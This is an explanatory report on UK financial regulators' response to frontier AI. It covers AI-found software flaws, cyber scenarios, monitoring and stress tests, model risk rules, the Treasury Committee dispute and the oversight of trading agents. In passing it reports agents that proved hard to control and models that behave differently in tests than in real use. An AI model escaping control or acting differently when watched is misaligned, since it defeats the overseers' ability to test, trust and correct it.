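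The number of flaws that AI finds creates a problem even if attackers gain nothing. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, about 20 times as many as usual. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, but had reported only 1,596 to its maintainers. Somebody has to check that each flaw is real, then write and test a fix. Every bank that uses the software then has to install the fix without breaking anything.

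Updates meant to protect customers can cause outages, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Suppose one update in a thousand does this. A bank that installs 200 updates a month will have an outage about every five months, but if it has to install 2,000, it will have about two a month. Testing updates first can lower the failure rate, but the flaws they are meant to fix stay open during testing.

The committee sketched three ways this might develop:

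| Scenario | Attackers and defenders | Main danger to finance |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them | Constant updates, and reliance on a handful of AI providers for defence |
| Middle | Large firms adapt, but smaller firms and suppliers struggle | Trouble at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, disrupts many firms at once |
| Worst | Attackers soon get powerful AI, and firms adapt too slowly | Attacks on several firms at once disrupt payments, trading and settlement |

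Even in the best case, banks that defend themselves with AI become more dependent on a few AI companies. The middle scenario seems the hardest for any one bank to prepare for, because a bank can do everything right and still lose service when a supplier's supplier fails.

### What firms were asked to do

The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury had issued a joint statement on 15 May 2026. It said that the cyber abilities of current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July the FPC strongly endorsed the statement, which told firms to:

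- make sure their boards understand the risks well enough to direct spending, including on old systems that their makers no longer support;
- find, rank and fix flaws faster and in larger numbers, using automation where appropriate;
- keep track of the outside software they use, including open-source components;
- limit who and what can reach their systems, and consider AI-based defences that can react as fast as an AI-driven attack;
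- be ready to recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

Much of this is ordinary good practice done faster. Small firms will find that hardest because they have fewer specialists and, as Benjamin said in Newcastle, strong defences are a financial burden for them.

### Planning for the day something fails

Oakes gave her speech the day before the joint statement came out. She called Mythos and GPT-5.5 a step change and "not the end of the road", but her main subject was how banks should prepare for disruption of any kind. The UK's operational resilience rules require a firm to be able to keep disruption to its important services within an acceptable limit, called an "impact tolerance", even in a severe but plausible event. The FPC's tolerance for critical payments is that firms can still make them on the day they are due.

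This approach assumes that some attacks and outages will happen, so it doesn't require predicting what AI will be able to do. But it still depends on which disruptions count as plausible, and Bailey wrote in July that frontier AI makes more severe ones plausible.

Oakes described two exercises that the Bank runs every two years. In SIMEX, about 40 of the most important firms work through a realistic crisis together. CORST, the FPC's cyber and operational stress test, is done on paper and assumes that a firm's defences have already failed. The 2022 test suggested that banks could give customers credit so they could keep buying things while payments were disrupted. The 2024 test revealed that firms were unsure whether they could legally put some payments first to protect financial stability, given their duty to treat customers fairly. The authorities clarified that they could.

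Both exercises in 2026 simulate a worldwide disruption at a cloud provider, a failure that could take down many banks' AI systems at once. The committee plans to publish the main findings of CORST in summer 2027. They will be useful, but firms take part voluntarily and only report what they would do. A recovery plan that seems workable may fail when thirty banks ask the same supplier for help. Oakes also warned that she had often seen capable staff who knew what to do in a crisis hold back because they feared blame.

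By its November 2026 meeting, the committee thought cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability. It pointed to more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models and recent incidents in which agents had proved hard to control, though it did not name the incidents. On the day of the meeting, the regulators published a joint consultation on managing cyber risk. The Bank had set up a forum in July where the most important firms with access to frontier models could share what they learned.

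The committee also warned that quantum computers, or frontier AI itself, might one day break some of the cryptographic methods that now keep payments and records secure. Under national guidance, organisations have until the end of 2031 to move their most important systems to stronger methods and until 2035 to move the rest, but the committee wants the firms that matter most to the financial system to finish sooner.

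Its expectations about recovery had also become firmer. In July it had asked whether some critical systems should need a "bare metal rebuild", which means reinstalling everything from scratch on clean machines. In November it said all firms should have credible backup arrangements for vital services, including the ability to carry out such a rebuild. The Bank is now working with the industry to identify the minimum set of payments and market activities that must continue through a severe disruption, starting with retail and wholesale payments and the settlement of gilt trades.

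## Are the committee's monitoring and the existing rules enough for AI?

Backup systems limit the damage after a failure. To prevent one, the FPC has to notice the problem as it builds, and regulators need rules that let them act. In 2023, Benjamin doubted that industry-specific rules were keeping pace with AI. The Bank's position has changed since then, and Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden has given the fullest account of it.

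### How the FPC watches AI

In April 2025 the FPC planned to monitor AI through surveys, an industry forum, and information the Bank gets from supervisors and market participants. According to the Bank of England, the committee wanted to know whether AI required further safeguards and when they might become appropriate.

The Bank and the FCA first surveyed firms about AI in 2019 and now do so every two years. The answers show the FPC how many firms use AI, what they use it for and who supplies it. But AI can change a lot between surveys. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) reports that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every four months in 2024. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in two years. Each firm also answers only for itself, so the survey can show that many funds use AI for trading without showing whether they would all sell the same bonds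 on the same day.

The AI Consortium is a forum that the Bank and the FCA set up in May 2025 to bring together financial firms, technology companies and academics. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, lists four subjects its members are working on: reliance on a few model providers, the spread of AI into sensitive uses such as credit and trading, ways to explain what generative AI produces, and whether AI could speed up contagion in markets. They have also discussed AI agents, and planned to publish a report in 2026. An expert at the forum can raise a danger that no questionnaire covers. But a trading firm has good commercial reasons not to describe its strategy in front of competitors, so the consortium is probably better at identifying a type of problem than at measuring it.

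Supervisors can ask a bank harder questions in private, and the PRA made AI one of their priorities for 2026. But they do not examine the models' inner workings. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Tom Mutton, a Bank of England director, says supervisors cannot check every position in a trading book, so they check the framework around it, and that the Bank is working out how to do the same for AI. David Geale of the FCA told the same hearing that regulators would probably not spot a rogue piece of data themselves. They would look for bad outcomes and expect the firm to trace the cause.

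This approach should catch a bank with weak controls. It is less useful for loans that take years to go bad, and it may miss a flaw that many well-run banks share. Bank of England staff also get some view of hedge funds and trading firms by meeting market participants the Bank does not regulate, but these meetings are only occasional.

The Bank also uses scenario analysis, in which staff work through different ways AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets. They can then check whether the Bank's stress tests cover a wide enough range of outcomes. This can reveal a weakness before anything goes wrong, but only if somebody thinks of the right scenario. Breeden said in June 2026 that "we were surprised this Spring" by how fast AI had advanced.

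None of these tools directly measures how similar firms' models are. Jonathan Hall told MPs that the diversity of the market was "quite hard for us to monitor", though he thought the FPC absolutely had to do it.

### Testing how firms and agents react to one another

The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario comes closest to filling that gap, because it runs in rounds. Firms say what they would do in a market shock, then the Bank tells them how their combined actions have changed the market and asks them again.

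Suppose pension funds say they would raise cash by selling £10 billion of gilts, and hedge funds say they would buy those gilts with money borrowed from banks, but the banks plan to lend less to hedge funds. Each plan is sensible, but they cannot all happen. In the next round, the pension funds learn that the hedge funds are no longer buying and that prices have fallen further, and the Bank finds out what the pension funds would sell instead. The Bank can use these rounds to test whether firms' reactions are compatible, the question Benjamin raised in the Lords.

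The Bank has not run such an exercise on AI. Hall said in October 2025 that the first one "was not on AI", but that a later one could use an AI-driven scenario. Six months later, Breeden wrote that the Bank's scenario analysis would help its stress tests, including system-wide exercises, cover a wide range of AI outcomes, but she did not promise an exercise devoted to AI.

Such an exercise would be hard to run. Staff at a fund can say what they would do in a crisis, but if an AI agent makes the decision, they can only guess. The fund would have to put the agent itself through the scenario more than once. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues point out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) that such models can answer the same question differently at different times. Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

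A simulation avoids some of these difficulties because researchers can build the agents themselves. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched one with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models manage portfolios in an artificial market, and researchers compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers control the models' information and limits, so they can change one thing at a time. For example, if forty agents built on the same language model all sell at once, the researchers could move half of them to a different model and see whether fewer sell at the same time.

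The BIS's *Project Logos* is also meant to examine whether agents amplify stress and what interventions might change their behaviour, according to a poster for the project. The BIS plans a proof of concept and a report, but it lists the project as ongoing and has posted no results.

The simulated agents may be more alike than real ones, because trading firms tend to build their own models and keep their instructions and risk limits secret. Even if the researchers learn which designs tend to herd, they would still need to find out how many firms use those designs and how much money those firms' agents control.

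### What existing rules require of a bank

The Bank calls its rules "technology-agnostic", meaning they apply to a bank's activities whatever technology it uses. In the October speech *Engaging with the machine*, Breeden (2024) argued that such rules last longer because regulators do not have to foresee how technology will develop. Hall made a similar case to MPs a year later, saying that firms know what outcomes the regulators expect and that those expectations stay the same when firms adopt new technology.

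Consider a bank that wants an AI model to set its mortgage rates. It would have to follow the PRA's 2023 principles on model risk, the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. When the PRA discussed these principles with chief risk officers in October 2025, it covered several topics specific to AI. In practice the bank would need to:

- decide how much model risk it will accept, and give the mortgage model closer attention than one that summarises emails;
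- understand well enough why the model gives one borrower a higher rate than another;
- check the data, and check for overfitting, where a model learns quirks of past data that will not recur;
- have people who did not build the model test it independently;
- keep monitoring the model once it is in use.

A bank that buys its model must meet the same standards as one that builds its own. Breeden doubted this would always be practical with the most complex models, because a bank may be unable to see how its supplier designed them. She suggested some requirements might eventually have to apply directly to model providers.

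The bank must also be able to name a senior manager who is responsible for the mortgage business, including its AI. Geale thinks this is one reason firms have been cautious, since "somebody is on the hook". The manager has to take reasonable steps to comply with the rules, but it is not obvious which steps are reasonable when a model keeps changing after the manager has approved it. The existing guidance was written before autonomous systems were common. When the regulators consulted firms in 2022, most agreed that practical guidance on this would help, but most were wary of making one senior manager specifically responsible for AI.

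Finally, the bank needs enough capital to survive a severe downturn. This is the most reassuring part of the Bank of England's case, because capital absorbs losses whatever caused them, so nobody has to predict which model will fail. But capital cannot restore a service after an outage, and hedge funds are not subject to banks' capital rules. The bank's loss estimates in a stress test could also repeat the mortgage model's mistake if they come from that model or another trained on the same data.

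### Why every bank can follow the rules and still be at risk

The people who validate the mortgage model can compare it with the bank's own records and with other models on the market, but they usually cannot see which models competitors have chosen. If ten banks test the same five products against similar standards, they may well all choose the same one. Careful validation could then make the banks more alike, even as it makes each one safer.

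Hall described to MPs how this could happen in trading even if nobody's model was wrong. His example was Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. Its traders had a very good model of what bonds should be worth, and they made a lot of money for years. After the Asian financial crisis and Russia's default, prices moved further from the model's values than the fund could withstand. In Hall's account, the fund had taken far too much risk, though its model had not become wrong.

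An excellent AI trading model could produce the same result across a whole market. Firms that use it would win business, firms without it would stop trading, and prices would become more accurate. But the market would then depend on one model, and a shock that the model handled badly would hurt nearly every firm. A supervisor checking whether each firm's model worked would find that it did until the shock.

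Hall separates the loss of diversity from the danger of a model with a hidden flaw that emerges when conditions change. Rules for single firms are more useful against the hidden flaw, because a firm can search for it, stress-test its model and keep an off switch ready. The FPC has to deal with the loss of diversity, since no single firm is responsible for it.

### The dispute with Parliament

The Treasury Committee was not satisfied with this approach. At the October 2025 hearing its chair, Dame Meg Hillier, asked the regulators whether they knew what they were looking for or were "waiting for something to go wrong before you act". In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach.

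They wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests specifically for market shocks driven by AI. They also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, and the FPC to use its power of recommendation if the Treasury was slow.

Breeden rejected the accusation in her reply of 1 April. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not commit to the separate AI test the MPs had asked for. Instead, she described the Bank's scenario analysis, an effort to include AI in cyber and operational tests, and simulations with foreign counterparts to find out when trading agents herd. She said that an AI provider could qualify for designation if its failure threatened financial stability, and that Treasury officials were gathering evidence.

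Hillier said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but called the Treasury's "apparent inertia" perplexing (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). The Treasury has since designated several large cloud providers but no specialist AI company, which meets only part of the MPs' request.

The MPs' accusation was unfair to the Bank's research, but they had a better case on its rules. Most of the work described in Breeden's letter is study, discussion or voluntary guidance. For instance, an industry taskforce that the Bank supports has published two scenarios of AI-assisted cyber attack for firms to test themselves against. These are useful, but firms don't have to use them. The letter's main example of rules written with AI in mind is the model risk principles, which date from 2023.

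The Bank could reply that firms were not asking for more. In a letter to the Chancellor on the same day, Breeden and Woods (2026) reported that most participants at three industry roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI rules or guidance. This is good evidence that the current rules do not hinder firms, but weaker evidence that the financial system is safe, because firms would bear the cost of new rules and none of them can see the whole system either.

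The FPC's own assessment also came out that day. The committee had found no sign that firms were using advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk, but it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). It asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

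### How Breeden's position changed

Three months later, Breeden told a European Central Bank conference that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers took this as a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

Breeden had already said in October 2024 that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous, evolving models". She concluded then that the Bank did not yet need to change how it supervised firms or to introduce macroprudential measures. She also proposed using stress tests to learn how AI trading models might interact, an idea that Project Logos took up twenty months later.

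Her view of human oversight changed more. In 2024 she wanted to consider where AI could make decisions automatically and where a human should be "in the loop", meaning that a person checks or approves what the system does. By June 2026 she thought it unrealistic to rely on this for everything an agent does.

If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checks take 83 hours, more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day. Thirty seconds is also too short to understand a complicated trade. People could still set limits in advance, review unusual actions and stop the agent if necessary, but somebody must decide who is responsible for what the agent does in between. Breeden said that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed", but she did not announce new rules.

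For trading, she raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI caused a meltdown. A halt gives people time to find out what is wrong. But it also stops investors who need cash from selling, and some may rush to sell if they expect a halt. If AI agents are also the main buyers, switching them off could remove the demand that would have steadied prices. The authorities would need to know what the agents do in a market before deciding when to stop them.

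Another option is to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. A fund whose agent held back from selling during a panic might lose money to competitors whose agents sold first, so few funds would want to do this alone. Regulators would probably have to require it of everyone trading in that market, which would fit Benjamin's general preference for regulating activities.

Payments raise more ordinary legal questions, such as who pays if someone asks an agent to book a holiday and it books the wrong one. Breeden wants regulators and industry to settle how customers give consent, especially for a series of transactions, and who is liable for mistakes and fraud. The Treasury intends to consult on how payments regulation should adapt.

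So far the Bank has moved fastest on cyber risk. The FPC had already promised the November consultation in its July report, as the banking trade body UK Finance (2026) noted at the time.

### What the European advisers propose

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their December 2025 report for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. They rank the features of AI that could make a crisis more likely or worse, putting the difficulty of monitoring complex AI systems first, dependence on a few providers second and the use of similar models third. If they are right about the difficulty of monitoring, the FPC should not be too reassured by finding little evidence of systemic risk.

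Their proposals go further than the Bank's. They would recalibrate banks' capital and liquidity requirements, strengthen circuit breakers, amend the rules on insider trading and market abuse, and adjust the facilities through which central banks lend in a crisis. They would also label financial products that use AI and make AI providers and users bear an appropriate share of the risk. Like the Bank, they want supervisors to have better skills and to cooperate across borders.

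Some of these ideas are easier to put into practice than others. Making providers bear risk could give them a reason to find flaws that no single bank can see. Higher capital requirements would protect banks against shared errors, but it is hard to say how much higher they should be when nobody has measured how similar the models are. Investors might learn very little from labels, since most UK firms in the 2026 survey already use AI. It would be more useful for funds to tell supervisors, in confidence, which underlying model they rely on. Cecchetti and colleagues say all their proposals need further analysis.

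### Should the regulators act now or wait?

The case for waiting is that firms still give AI agents little autonomy in the functions that matter most to financial stability, and existing rules cover much of what could go wrong at a single bank. Detailed rules might soon be out of date, and they could do harm in the meantime. For example, if regulators approved only certain designs, firms would have a strong reason to adopt the same ones. Banks might also give up tools that would have improved their lending or fraud defences.

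The case for acting now is that rules take years to make. About five years passed between the FPC's 2021 warning about cloud and other suppliers and the first designations of critical third parties. If trading agents spread quickly in 2027 and regulators took as long to respond, the new rules would arrive around 2032. Breeden herself warned in 2024 that it is hard to deal with a technology's risks once its use "reaches systemic scale".

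Whether to add a measure now should depend on what it would cost if the danger turned out to be small. Regulators could require firms to report which models their trading agents run on, how much money the agents control and whether staff have tested a way to stop them. This would be fairly cheap and would give the FPC much of the evidence it lacks. The supplier reports due from March 2027 will cover part of it, but a list of suppliers does not show what an agent is allowed to do. Higher capital requirements or limits on the use of agents would cost much more, so the case for delaying them until regulators have seen the reports is stronger.
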